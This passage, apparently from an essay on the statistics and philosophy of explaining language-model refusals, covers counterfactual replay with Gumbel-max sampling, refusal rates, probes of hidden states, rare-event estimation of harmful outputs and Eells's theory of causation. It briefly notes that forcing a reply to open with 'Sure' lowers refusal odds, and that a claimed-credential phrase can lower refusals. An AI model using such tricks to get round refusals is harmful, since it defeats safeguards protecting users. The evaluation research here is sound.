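Here p(t) is the probability of token t, and g(t) is a random number from the Gumbel distribution. A program can generate g(t) by drawing u uniformly between 0 and 1 and computing −log(−log u). This method selects each token with probability exactly p(t), so its outputs have the same distribution as those of any other correct sampler.

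For example, suppose "I'm" has a probability of 0.88 and "Here" 0.12, and their noise values are 0.2 and 2.6. Adding the noise to the natural log of each probability gives totals of 0.07 for "I'm" and 0.48 for "Here", so the text begins with "Here". Suppose that removing a phrase from the prompt changes the probabilities to 0.95 and 0.05. With the same noise, the totals are 0.15 and −0.40, so the text would have begun with "I'm".

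Chatzi and colleagues note that a replay starting partway through a text needs the random number generator's state at that point, not just the original seed. If the investigator changes the fifth token and restarts the generator from the seed, the sixth token receives the noise that originally belonged to the first. Their program therefore stores the generator's state at every position. In their illustration, a model outputs that its favourite colour is blue, the colour of the sea. When they replace "blue" with "purple" and keep the noise unchanged, the output continues with the colour of lavender. With fresh noise, it continues with something unrelated.

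The main argument for the Gumbel-max sampler is that it satisfies counterfactual stability. If the original text contained token t, the replay can switch to another token t′ only if the change multiplies the probability of t′ by a larger factor than the probability of t. In the example with 0.6 and 0.4, the change multiplies the answer's probability by 1.75 and halves the refusal's, so an answer would have remained an answer.

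That matches the result from the sampler that always lists "refuse" first, but the two samplers can give different results when there are more than two options. Suppose the probabilities are 0.5 for refusing, 0.3 for answering and 0.2 for asking a question, in that order, and a draw of 0.55 produces an answer. A change to the prompt then shifts the probabilities to 0.58, 0.41 and 0.01. The same draw now produces a refusal, although the answer's probability grew by 37% and the refusal's by only 16%. The Gumbel-max sampler cannot switch from an answer to a refusal in this case if its random numbers stay the same.

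The appeal of stability doesn't show that a given company's sampler has it. Chatzi and colleagues also warn that top-k or top-p truncation can break it. Ravfogel and colleagues defend their choice by noting that psychologists have long modelled human choices as scores plus noise. They prove that if a sampler adds noise in this way and still matches the model's probabilities, the noise must have a Gumbel distribution, but a sampler doesn't have to work by adding noise.

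### Recovering the noise from a text

The investigator often has a text but no record of the random numbers used to sample it. Ravfogel and colleagues show how to work backwards from the text to random numbers that could have produced the token at each position, if the investigator has the model's logits and assumes a Gumbel-max sampler.

1. Draw a total score for the token that actually appeared, from the distribution that the winning score would have.
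2. Draw a total score for every other token, allowing only values below the winner's.
3. Subtract each token's logit from its total, which leaves the noise.

The result is one set of noise values that would have produced the observed text. Many other sets would have too, so the investigator repeats the procedure. To find out whether the model would have refused without the phrase "I am a doctor", the investigator could recover 1,000 sets of noise values, replay each one without the phrase, and count the refusals.

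Ravfogel and colleagues used the method to look for side effects of changes to a model. They edited GPT2-XL, an old and small model, so that it would place the Louvre in Rome, and replayed 75 sentences in which the original model had placed it in Paris. Just over half of the new versions mentioned Rome. Other details also changed, such as the museum's founder and founding date. In another test, a model with additional training described an Egyptian weightlifter as a squash player. Small differences in wording accumulate, and once two texts have diverged, the noise for the fortieth token applies to a different sentence in each. It is then doubtful whether reusing the noise still holds anything relevant fixed.

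### Whether the method favours the wrong thing

Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, object that the method favours the observed token even when its meaning has changed. In their example, a model playing a text adventure meets a bear and chooses option 2, which is to hide. In the counterfactual, it meets a lion instead, and option 2 is to face the animal. Noise that favoured the token "2" in the first scene also favours it in the second, so the replay makes the model more likely to act recklessly with the lion because it was cautious with the bear.

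The same could happen with refusals. "Here" might usually begin "Here is how" under one prompt and "Here is why I can't help" under another. With the recovered noise, the model would then produce the same word but could refuse instead of answering.

Pona and colleagues propose holding the meaning of the output fixed instead. The investigator first chooses a set of categories, such as cautious and reckless, and assigns the original output to one of them. The method then infers which category the output would have had in the new situation, and generates an output that fits. In tests with a text game, short biographies and Reddit comments, the method preserved the original meaning more consistently than replaying the tokens did. It also doesn't need access to the model's logits.

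The original program chose tokens, so the investigator added the noise that this method attaches to a category. The method therefore answers a different question, although it is appealing for studying refusals because the category could simply be whether the output refuses. Better consistency makes the results more useful for some purposes, but it doesn't show that they are closer to what the program would have done.

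*Gumbel Machine* (McNichols, Scarlatos and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed to show students an improved version of their own work instead of an unfamiliar example essay. The system treats a student's text as if a language model had written it, and recovers noise that would have produced it. It then generates a new version using the same noise and a prompt for a higher-scoring text. Teachers can adjust how strongly the noise influences the result.

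On 4,689 summaries by school students, the rewritten texts had a similarity to the originals of 0.39, where 1 means identical. Agreement between the intended and estimated scores was 0.67, where 1 is perfect. Giving a model examples to imitate achieved only 0.31 and 0.33, respectively. Finding and replacing individual words kept the texts more similar, at 0.50, but agreement was only 0.10. Extra training on scored essays accounts for part of the system's success. The students never used a sampler, so the recovered noise can't be a record of anything that happened. It is a good way to make one text resemble another, but that isn't evidence about what would have happened otherwise.

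### How likely it is that a phrase was needed

An investigator who doesn't know how the sampler works can still say something about individual samples. The probability of necessity is the chance that an outcome which occurred with some factor would not have occurred without it, with everything else held fixed. The computer scientists Jin Tian and Judea Pearl derived bounds on it in 2000. If q1 is the non-refusal rate with a phrase and q0 the rate without it, the probability that a given non-refusal needed the phrase lies between

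(q1 − q0) / q1 and (1 − q0) / q1

If the first number is negative, the lower bound is 0, and if the second is above 1, the upper bound is 1.

Suppose a phrase raises the non-refusal rate from 0.1 to 0.6, and consider 100 equally likely settings of the noise. Of these, 60 give a non-refusal with the phrase and ten give one without it. If all ten are among the 60, the other 50 needed the phrase, and 50/60 is 0.83. If none of the ten is among the 60, all 60 needed it. So the probability that a non-refusal given with the phrase needed the phrase lies between 0.83 and 1.

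If a single draw decides the outcome, each of the two samplers in the earlier example reaches one of these limits. The sampler that always lists "refuse" first gives 0.83, and the one that lists the more likely option first gives 1. The Gumbel-max sampler also gives 0.83 in this case.

Redrawing the noise gives a different number, 0.9, which is the probability that a fresh sample from the prompt without the phrase is a refusal. This probability is the same whatever the original sample was, so it describes the prompt without the phrase and gives no information about the original sample.

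| Non-refusal rate without the phrase | Non-refusal rate with the phrase | Chance that a given non-refusal needed the phrase, noise held fixed | Chance of a refusal without the phrase, noise redrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 1 | 1 |
| 1% | 10% | 0.90 to 1 | 0.99 |
| 10% | 35% | 0.71 to 1 | 0.90 |
| 10% | 60% | 0.83 to 1 | 0.90 |
| 10% | 10% | 0 to 1 | 0.90 |

The third row has the same rates as Woodward's case of paresis with two possible causes. Woodward would say only that the syphilis may or may not have been responsible. For a seeded sampler, we can say more precisely that at least 71% of such non-refusals would have been refusals without the phrase. For a truly random process, Lewis would deny that there is any fact about what would have happened without the phrase, so the bounds would describe nothing.

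The last row is the most troubling. A phrase that has no effect on the refusal rate might still have been needed for every non-refusal, or for none. For example, an extra space in the prompt might shift the boundaries enough to turn one answer into a refusal and one refusal into an answer. A replay would then show that sample 37 depended on the space. This seems to satisfy Woodward's condition, but hardly anyone would accept the space as the reason the model answered.

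### What a claim about one sample has to specify

"The model answered because of the phrase" could therefore mean three things. It might mean that the phrase raises the non-refusal rate from 10% to 60%, which anyone can check by drawing new samples. It might mean that most of the non-refusals would have been refusals without the phrase, which follows from those rates if something determined each outcome. Or it might mean that this output would have been a refusal without the phrase, which requires a replay to check.

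A claim of the last kind is incomplete unless the investigator states what they changed in the prompt and whether they used the same noise. If they did, they must also specify the sampler, how the noise lined up with the tokens of the new text, and whether they aimed to preserve the tokens or their meaning. Using the original sampler also requires the recorded random numbers and arithmetic that gives the same result every time. Few people outside the company that runs a model have all of this. Outsiders can usually draw more samples, though, and a claim based on fresh noise has the advantage of not depending on how a programmer ordered the tokens.

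## Explaining the refusal rate instead of the single output

Drawing new samples measures the refusal rate, which can be fully explained even if no single output can. The rate depends on the weights, the prompt and the temperature, much as the chance that Woodward's particle crosses a barrier depends on the barrier's width.

Language models are unusually well suited to this kind of explanation. A model scores the possible next tokens with a forward pass, a fixed calculation that turns the prefix (the prompt plus any output so far) into logits. Apart from rounding, the same prefix always gives the same logits. Anyone who has the weights can edit a word of the prompt, or an intermediate value in the calculation, and rerun it to see how the probabilities change.

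### From a gap in scores to a refusal rate

In the simplest case, the whole response is one token, either "refuse" or "answer". The softmax formula then depends only on the gap d, the logit for refusing minus the logit for answering:

P(refuse) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d / T))

A gap of 2.20 gives a refusal rate of 90% at temperature 1. Halving the temperature has the same effect as doubling the gap, so the rate rises to about 99% at temperature 0.5. At temperature 2 it falls to 75%. If only the temperature has changed, that change fully explains why the rate is 75% rather than 90%.

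Changes to the prompt or the weights affect the refusal rate by changing the gap. The table shows the effect of lowering the gap by 1 at temperature 1.

| Gap before | Refusal rate before | Refusal rate after | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.60 | 99.0% | 97.3% | 1.7 |
| 2.20 | 90.0% | 76.9% | 13 |
| 0 | 50.0% | 26.9% | 23 |
| −2.20 | 10.0% | 3.9% | 6 |

The odds of a refusal fall by the same factor, about 2.7, in every row. The fall in percentage points is largest around 50% because the slope of the curve, p(1 − p)/T, is greatest when p is one half. A phrase such as "I am a doctor" could therefore lower the refusal rate a lot on a borderline prompt and hardly at all on a prompt that the model nearly always refuses, even though it moves the gap equally in both. The small change in the first row still matters to anyone counting harmful answers, because non-refusals rise from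 1.0% to 2.7% of samples.

### Why one forward pass does not show the rate

Real responses contain many tokens, and each token needs its own forward pass. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, write the probability of a complete response x as a product over its tokens. The refusal rate is the sum of these products over every response that the judge would count as a refusal:

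P(refusal) = Σ B(x) p(x), where p(x) = p(x1) × p(x2 | x1) × p(x3 | x1, x2) × …

All probabilities are for a given prompt, and B(x) is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A single forward pass supplies only one factor in each product. In the invented example with two possible first tokens, the first pass gives "I'm" a probability of 0.88. To calculate the overall refusal rate of 0.90, the investigator also needs the refusal rates after each token, 0.99 for "I'm" and 0.24 for "Here", which the first pass doesn't provide.

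The first token therefore accounts for only part of the refusal rate. If a phrase lowered the first gap by 1 and left everything later unchanged, the probability of "I'm" would fall from 0.88 to 0.73 and the refusal rate from 0.90 to 0.79. Even a phrase that made "I'm" impossible would leave a refusal rate of 0.24, because some texts that begin with "Here" become refusals.

One forward pass over a finished text gives the probability of exactly that text. In studying harmful outputs, Jones and colleagues use the probability of one particular harmful sentence as a substitute for sampling. They acknowledge that this probability may not reflect how often the model gives useful harmful instructions, since the model could word the same instructions in many other ways. Repeated sampling gives a better estimate of that frequency but takes far more compute.

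### One rate, or a mixture of prompts

Safety tests usually report a single refusal rate for a whole set of prompts. A rate of 50% might mean that the model refuses each prompt half of the time, or that it always refuses half of the prompts and never refuses the rest. In the second case, the prompt fully determines whether the model refuses, and the outcomes look random only to an investigator who hasn't noticed how the prompts differ.

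If every prompt has a refusal probability of 0.5, one can ask what that probability depends on. If hidden differences between the prompts produce the pattern instead, no prompt has that probability, and a search for its mechanism would find nothing. In that case, the proportion of prompts with the hidden feature still explains why the model refuses half the pool rather than a third. On the dependency account this is a good explanation, because a pool with a different mixture would have had a different rate.

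The philosopher Glymour also argues for explaining the frequency, which he would do by deriving it from a statistical description of the mechanism that produces the instances. We can derive the frequency this way for both versions of the 50% pool, but from different facts.

Distinguishing the two situations takes at least two samples per prompt, because with one sample about half of the responses will be refusals either way. With two samples, exactly one of the two responses will be a refusal for about half of the prompts if every prompt has a refusal probability of 0.5, but for none of the prompts in the mixed pool. With ten samples, most prompts in the even pool will give three to seven refusals, and only about one in 500 will give ten identical outcomes, while every prompt in the mixed pool will give either zero or ten refusals.

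Most real pools lie between these extremes. In Larsen's, most prompts never flipped, but copyright requests often did. For any pool, the expected share of prompts on which two samples disagree is 2(m(1 − m) − V), where m is the pooled refusal rate and V is the variance of the rates across prompts. At a pooled rate of 90%, the share is 18% if every prompt has the same refusal rate, and zero if the model always refuses 90% of the prompts and never refuses the rest.

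The running example avoids this problem because it involves only one prompt, but a similar problem can arise. If a company sent a tenth of all requests to a version of the model that never refused this prompt, and the rest to a version that always refused it, 100 samples would also contain about 90 refusals. Drawing more samples would not reveal the mixture unless the investigator could see which version produced each one. The random seed is also a hidden difference between samples, but it is harmless here because the share of seeds that lead to a refusal is the refusal rate.

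### Predicting outcomes from internal states

As a model computes logits from the prefix, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token. If the refusal rate depends on the forward pass, these hidden states may carry information about text that the model has not yet written. Researchers usually check for this with a linear probe, a simple formula fitted to predict some property from a hidden state.

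Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, fitted probes to four open models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They sampled one response to each of 2,500 harmful and 6,750 harmless prompts, and used a vote of four classifiers to label whether each final response was a refusal. The probes predicted this label from the hidden state at the first token of the reasoning, with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.95. AUROC is the chance that a probe gives a randomly chosen refusal a higher score than a randomly chosen non-refusal, so guessing scores 0.5. Probes given only the identity of the first token scored close to 0.5.

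With one response per prompt, a probe can score well just by learning which prompts have high refusal rates, so a high score doesn't show that whether the model refuses is already settled by the first token. If a model refuses half of the prompts 95% of the time and the other half 5% of the time, a probe that detects only which half a prompt belongs to would have an AUROC of 0.95. But it could not distinguish sample 37 from sample 12, which came from the same prompt. The results of Ri and colleagues are good evidence that hidden states carry information about the refusal rate, but they don't establish whether the states carry anything more.

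A smaller experiment illustrates how an internal signal can reflect the content of a request without determining whether the model refuses it. *What the model knows but does not say* (2026) looked for internal signs of safety concern while a medical model was still reading a request. The signs appeared for 11 of the 14 requests the model later refused and for the six harmful requests it answered, but for none of 20 harmless ones. Signs of an explicit refusal mostly appeared only after the model had begun to write.

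Accurate prediction also doesn't show that the output depends on the hidden state, because a probe might detect something that has no influence on the output. Dependence can be tested by changing the hidden state and checking whether the output changes. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) did this for decisions about whether to call an external tool. Hidden states from before the model wrote anything predicted the decision, and shifting them in the relevant direction could reverse it. Shifts in an unrelated direction reversed no decisions. Woodward's condition requires this kind of evidence, although the behaviour here was tool use rather than refusal.

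In *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025) tried to predict the outcome distribution, which is the probability of each possible final outcome from a given prefix. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) had suggested that hidden states might make this possible without compute-intensive sampling. Zur and colleagues had Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, answer ten multiple-choice mathematics questions. At each token of its reasoning, they estimated the outcome distribution by sampling many continuations, then fitted probes to predict that distribution from the hidden state at the same token.

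The researchers scored the probes by KL loss, which is zero when the predicted distribution matches the estimated one. Always predicting the single most common answer gave a loss of 0.85. Probes on Llama's own hidden states achieved 0.11, and probes on the hidden states of another model, Gemma 2 2B, given the same text, achieved 0.19. Most of the information was therefore available in the text so far. Llama's own states seemed to add a little more, but the difference may arise only because Gemma is a smaller model and represents the text less well. The probes were tested on held-out tokens, which is an easier test than new questions because the outcome distribution often stays almost the same from one token to the next.

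In a second experiment, on four questions, Zur and colleagues pushed the model's hidden states towards a chosen answer and counted how often the final answer changed to match. In the example they describe, steering worked fairly well until the model wrote "loss", which nearly settled the answer, and hardly worked afterwards. Across token positions, success correlated at 0.57 with the chosen answer's original probability. They interpret this as showing that models are easiest to steer while they are uncertain. The data fit a narrower claim at least as well, that a model is easier to steer towards an answer it already had some chance of giving.

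It is harder to show that a model's hidden states carry information about outputs it did not write. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) trained small models to find routes through networks of numbered points. Each network had two correct routes and a decoy, with no intermediate points in common. The researchers compressed the hidden states for the prompt and for each route into separate short codes. They then measured the mutual information between the prompt's code and each route's code, which is how much knowing one code reduces uncertainty about the other. When a model had correctly written one route, its hidden states for the prompt shared 7.6 times as much information with the other correct route as with the decoy. On longer routes, the same kind of model found a correct route only 60% of the time, and the ratio was 1.45.

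The range of this information depended on the task. In an artificial grammar, where nearby tokens matter most, the information that the prefix shared with later steps fell to about a fifth within ten tokens. A refusal might be more like a route, since it shapes a whole response, but Ustaomeroglu and colleagues did not test refusals. Their method also averages over many prompts, so it can't be used to interpret a single one.

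Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, tried something similar and found no clear signal. One probe for unchosen routes scored 2%, against 19.5% for a baseline that used only the text and the observed choice. In a later test with better controls, the probe was right 52.1% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The probe may have been too weak to find the information, so Sion does not conclude that it was absent. A successful probe would also be ambiguous, because it might reconstruct the unchosen route from the prompt, or identify the chosen route and work out the unchosen one by elimination.

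If an investigator has one output and cannot sample more, a predicted refusal rate may be enough. In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026) trained a copy of a model to forecast, from one of the model's reasoning texts, how often the model would give the same answer again. They took the correct values from ten runs per prompt. On mathematics, logic and fact-checking tasks, the forecasts were more accurate than those of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 given the same texts, and used less than a ten-thousandth of the computing power. A similar forecaster for refusals could estimate from sample 37 alone that the refusal rate was high, but it would not identify what the rate depended on.

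### How many samples a claim about a rate needs

A single non-refusal is weak evidence about the refusal rate. It is only twice as likely if the rate is 80% as if it is 90%, and at the usual 95% confidence level it rules out only rates above 95%. So someone who sees a model answer a request it normally refuses has learned almost nothing about whether the model has changed.

Taking more samples makes the estimated refusal rate more precise, but slowly. If 30 samples contain no refusals, the refusal rate is below about 10% with 95% confidence, because a rate of 10% would produce none only 4% of the time. The 90 refusals in the running example are compatible with a rate from about 83% to 94%.

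Comparing two conditions takes more samples. Telling a rate of 90% from one of 80% takes about 200 samples per condition, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a 5% false-positive rate. Telling 90% from 85% takes almost 700. If a phrase lowers the logit gap by 1, detecting the effect takes about 70 samples per condition when the refusal rate starts at 50%, but about 1,000 when it starts at 99%. It is therefore easiest to find out what a refusal depends on by studying prompts that the model refuses about half the time, provided that the same factors affect the other prompts.

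### When the behaviour is rare

Many harmful outputs are far rarer than one in ten. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five models, once each with greedy decoding and 10,000 times each at temperature 1. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful response to 1.6% of the requests with greedy decoding, and at least one harmful response to 74.0% of them with 10,000 samples per request. For Olmo 3 7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

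Counts of this kind depend heavily on the judge's accuracy. If a judge wrongly labelled one harmless output in 10,000 as harmful, 63% of the requests would appear to have at least one harmful response even if the model never gave any. The differences between the five models make it unlikely that such errors explain the whole result, but a single error can change whether a request counts as having "at least one in 10,000". The estimated probability for each request is therefore more informative.

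Direct sampling soon becomes impractical. Liu and colleagues put the cost of reliably estimating a probability of about 1 in 100,000 at around a million samples. Angell and colleagues reduce the cost by importance sampling. They draw outputs from an altered copy of the model that produces harmful text more often, and then correct for the alteration:

estimated probability = average of h(x) × p(x) / q(x)

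Here h(x) is 1 if the judge finds the output harmful and 0 otherwise, p(x) is the output's probability under the original model, and q(x) is its probability under the altered one. A harmful output that the alteration made 5,000 times more likely counts as 1/5,000 of a harmful output. The method matched the estimates from direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Angell and colleagues also found that innocuous rewording of a request could change the probability of a harmful response by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording may not hold for another.

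Liu and colleagues sample only from the original model, but pause partway through to decide which texts to continue. Suppose 100 partly written outputs each have a weight of 0.01, and the hidden states of five resemble those of texts heading for the rare behaviour. The program might replace those five with 50 copies that weigh 0.001 each, and cut the other 95 down to 50 that weigh 0.019 each. The total weight of each group stays the same, so the final estimate is correct on average even if the program groups the texts badly. This is a sensible use for imperfect probes, because a bad one only wastes samples. A related method in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) searches the space of hidden states directly and estimates how much probability lies in the regions that lead to the event.

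Developers also need to know about prompts that nobody has tested. Jones and colleagues estimate the probability of the behaviour for each prompt in a small set, then extrapolate from the ten highest values, which tend to follow a regular curve as the number of prompts grows. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is a wide margin, and a forecast from ten values depends heavily on which prompts happened to be in the set. But the method accounts for the few prompts that often carry most of the risk, which a pooled average would hide.

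### The output that actually occurred

Someone who has just read a harmful answer may object to explaining the refusal rate, because the harm came from a single output and the rate concerns every output the model might have written.

An explanation of the refusal rate is still about this case. Facts about the weights and the prompt explain why this particular request had a one in ten chance of getting an answer, just as physics explains why Woodward's ice cube was so likely to melt. For most practical purposes, this is what people need to know after an incident, because they can change the rate for the next user but not the output that was already sampled.

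The refusal rate also helps an investigator decide what kind of incident occurred. If the investigator sends the same prompt another 100 times and the model answers ten times, the model often fails on this prompt and the harmful answer was an ordinary result. If it refuses all 100 times, either the answer was a rare event or something about the original run was different. The investigator should leave the original output out of the count, since the prompt was chosen for testing because the model answered it. Rare events are expected when enough people use a model. At the 2.5 billion messages a day that ChatGPT reportedly receives, a behaviour with a one-in-a-million probability per message would occur about 2,500 times a day.

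The objection is right in one respect, though, because the rate explains any two non-refusals from the same prompt in the same way, even if one gives complete instructions from the start and the other begins as an apology and then changes course. Sample 37 had a refusal probability of 0.90 before its first token but ended as an answer, so that probability must have fallen almost to zero at some point in its text, and that point is specific to this output.

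## How the probability of a refusal changes as the text is written

Let p_t be the probability that a response will be a refusal, given the prompt and the first t tokens. Before the first token, this is the refusal rate across all samples for the prompt, so p_0 is 0.90 in the running example. After the last token, it is 1 if the judge finds a refusal and 0 if it doesn't. The values in between make up the sample's probability trajectory, which connects the refusal rate to the outcome of this one sample.

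Suppose sample 37 begins "This can be done". The table shows invented values for its trajectory, with the rest of the answer counted as a single step.

| Text so far | Refusal probability | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 0.90 | |
| This | 0.88 | −0.02 |
| This can | 0.35 | −0.53 |
| This can be | 0.30 | −0.05 |
| This can be done | 0.02 | −0.28 |
| Complete answer | 0 | −0.02 |

Most responses that open with "This" continue with "is something I can't help with", so the first token barely changes the probability of a refusal. Responses that open with "This can" are seldom refusals, although one that opens with "This can be dangerous" might be. If the text instead reads "This can be done", the word "done" removes most of the remaining chance of a refusal. The model never calculates these probabilities. Researchers estimate them by sampling, as in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*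 (2025), where models rewrite the rest of a response several times from longer and longer prefixes.

### Why the probability has no predictable direction

The refusal probability before a token is always the average of its possible values after the token:

p_t = Σ q(i) × r(i)

Here q(i) is the probability that token i comes next, and r(i) is the refusal probability if it does. Suppose "can" had a probability of 0.1 after "This". Since "can" lowers the refusal probability from 0.88 to 0.35, the other tokens must raise it to an average of (0.88 − 0.1 × 0.35) / 0.9, or about 0.94, to keep the expected value at 0.88.

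Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. Aldous (2013), in *Using Prediction Market Data to Illustrate Undergraduate Probability*, explains the idea through gambling. A gambler's fortune over a series of fair bets is a martingale, and so is the probability of any event as information about it comes in. If a ticket pays one dollar when the response turns out to be a refusal, its fair price starts at 90 cents and then follows p_t. No rule for when to sell the ticket, such as selling at the first sharp fall, changes the average return. The theorem behind this requires that the process stop eventually. *Autoregressive Decoding as a Martingale* (2026), which applies the same mathematics to next-token probabilities, points out that a limit on output length guarantees this.

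All of this assumes that the model samples its own tokens. A user who forces the response to begin with "Sure" can predictably lower the refusal probability.

The averaging rule also limits how likely a token can be if it causes a large fall in the refusal probability. The other tokens can't take the refusal probability above 1, so a token that lowers it from 0.88 to 0.35 can have a probability of at most 0.12/0.65, or 18%. While a refusal is still likely, only unlikely tokens can cause a large fall. The limit loosens as a refusal becomes less likely. "Done" lowered the refusal probability from 0.30 to 0.02 and could have had a probability as high as 71%.

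### How much the probability must move

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, measure how much a probability moves by adding up the squares of its changes. The expected total depends only on the starting probability.

1. At each step the average of the new values equals the old value. It follows that the average squared change equals the average of the squared new values minus the square of the old one.
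2. When these differences are added over the whole text, everything cancels except the average of the squared final value minus p_0².
3. The final value is 0 or 1, so squaring it makes no difference, and its average is p_0.
4. The expected total is therefore p_0 − p_0², or p_0(1 − p_0).

At a refusal rate of 0.90, the squared changes in the probability of a refusal add up to an average of 0.09 per sample. The total for sample 37 is 0.36, four times the average, which is unsurprising for an improbable outcome. If a single token settled whether each response was a refusal, the total would be 0.01 for each refusal and 0.81 for each non-refusal, and the average would still be 0.09. A non-refusal in which the probability fell steadily in 90 steps of 0.01 would have a total of only 0.009. The total is therefore a rough measure of how suddenly the probability fell.

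The result also implies that the refusal probability can change gradually only in long texts, so short refusals must contain bigger jumps. If no token ever moved the probability by more than 0.01, each squared change would be at most 0.0001, and the probability would take at least 900 tokens on average to reach 0 or 1.

Augenblick and Rabin developed the measure to test whether people revise their beliefs sensibly. In a large set of forecasts about world events, they found about 20% more movement than the forecasters' gain in certainty justified. One could test a probe that predicts refusal probabilities the same way, since its predictions should not move more on average than the true probabilities do. Trajectories estimated from a few samples per prefix will fail this test even if nothing is wrong with the model, because sampling error adds movement.

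### What a fall can reveal

The probability of a refusal must fall from 0.90 to 0 in every sample that doesn't refuse, so a fall is expected. If the fall is sharp and early, it is also expected to come at an improbable token.

Even a large fall in the probability of a refusal doesn't distinguish non-refusals from refusals, because it can happen in both. Aldous makes a similar point about elections. If every candidate starts with less than a 20% chance of winning, on average five of them will pass 20% at some point. Only one can win, so about four will pass 20% and then lose, without any special cause. In the running example, the chance of a non-refusal starts at 0.10, and the probability that it ever reaches 0.50 is at most 0.10/0.50, or 20%. Up to 20 samples in 100 might therefore reach 0.50, although only ten end as non-refusals. Someone who examined only those ten would miss the refusals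 that also reached 0.50.

An investigator can find out whether the probability of a refusal fell suddenly or gradually, and at which words. In sample 37, "can" and "done" account for 0.81 of the total fall of 0.90. In other models, most of the change may come earlier. *SDialog* (2025), which describes a toolkit for building and studying conversational systems, reports that Llama 3 8B gave "I" an average probability of 0.95 as the first token of its responses to harmful requests. For harmless requests, the most likely first token was "Here", at only 0.26. If nearly all responses that open with "I" are refusals, most of the change in the probability of a refusal on harmful requests probably happens at the first token.

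Once the investigator has picked out "can", the next question is why the model wrote it. The token had a probability of 0.1, the same as sample 37's initial probability of not refusing, so the philosophers' disagreements about improbable outcomes all apply here too. But this narrower question is much easier to investigate, because a single forward pass gives the token's probability. The investigator can find out without sampling whether a phrase in the prompt raised it from 0.01 to 0.1.

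### Eells's four relations

If "can" made an answer so much more likely, did the model answer because of it? In 1991 the philosopher Ellery Eells proposed a theory that uses trajectories to decide such questions. His chapter *Token-level probabilistic causation*, which went online in 2009, is about causation between particular events, which philosophers call "tokens". This meaning is unrelated to the tokens of a language model.

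The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Singular Causation and the Evolution of Probabilities in Time* describes four relations an outcome can have to an earlier event. The table applies them to tokens in samples that did not refuse, using invented probabilities of not refusing.

| The model answered... | Condition | Example | Before the token | Just after | Lowest point from then on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
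| because of the token | The probability rises and stays above its earlier value | "can" in sample 37 | 0.12 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| despite the token | It falls, and recovers only gradually | "I'm" in a response that apologises and then answers | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| independently of the token | It stays the same | "simply" in "This can simply be done" | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| autonomously of the token | It rises, then drops back to its earlier value or lower | "Here" in a response that explains why it shouldn't help, then helps | 0.10 | 0.76 | 0.05 |

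*Causation, Probability, and the Continuity Bind* (Peressini, 2017) also gives Eells's measures of degree. The degree to which an outcome happened because of an event is the outcome's lowest probability after the event minus its probability before the event, which is 0.53 for "can". The degree to which an outcome happened despite an event is the immediate fall in its probability, which is 0.09 for "I'm".

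In Peressini's statement of the theory, "because of" also requires the probability to be high after the event. Under the encyclopedia's wording, the model answered because of the word "This", which raised the probability of a non-refusal from 0.10 to 0.12. Peressini's wording rules this out, since 0.12 isn't high. His version seems better, because otherwise the model could be said to have answered because of almost any word near the start of its answer. But "high" is vague, and the theory has no threshold for it.

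Peressini mainly criticises Eells's theory for requiring the probability to jump at the moment of a cause. As a golf ball rolls towards the hole, its position half a second from the hole matters, and so do its positions a quarter and an eighth of a second from it, without end. If the probability jumped at each of these, it would never settle at a value from which it could make its final jump. A text avoids this problem because it has finitely many tokens and its refusal probability changes only when the model adds one, so "just before" and "just after" a token have exact meanings.

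### Causes that make their effects less likely

Discussions of this problem often use golf examples, following one by Deborah Rosen. In hers, a golfer slices a drive and sends the ball well wide of the hole, but it bounces off a tree and goes in. The slice seems to have caused the hole-in-one even though it made one less likely.

In a variant that Peressini discusses, a squirrel bumps a slowly rolling putt. The ball had a 25% chance of going in, and balls that squirrels bump go in only 5% of the time, but this bump sends the ball straight at the hole and raises its chance to 80%. Eells's theory gives the natural verdict that the ball went in because of the bump, since the verdict depends on the change from 25% to 80% and not on how squirrels usually affect putts. Likewise, words of warning may usually make a refusal more likely, but "dangerous" in "This is only dangerous if" might make one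 less likely. An average over many responses could therefore mislead an investigator about a particular one.

The slice is a harder case for Eells's theory. He can say that the ball went in because of the slice only if it was already on course for the lucky bounce when it left the club, so that its chance of going in was higher than before the swing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, it is doubtful that these are the natural probabilities to use, or that different ones would change anyone's judgement. The problem is clearer in a response that opens "I'm sorry for the delay. Here is how". "I'm sorry" makes an answer very unlikely, and nothing has yet determined that "for the delay" will follow. Eells's theory implies that the model answered despite the apology, which seems right. But if the slice had left the bounce equally undetermined, the theory would also imply that the ball went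 in despite the slice, and many people would still call the slice a cause.

*Causal Factors, Inference and Explanation* contrasts the kicked golf ball with a plant that someone has sprayed with herbicide. The two cases can have the same probabilities but differ in what caused what. One way to tell them apart is to track how the probability changes over time. The ball's chance recovers as soon as it leaves the squirrel, while the chance that Railton's milkweed survives drops to 0.05 and rises only over the following hours. The milkweed therefore survived despite the herbicide.

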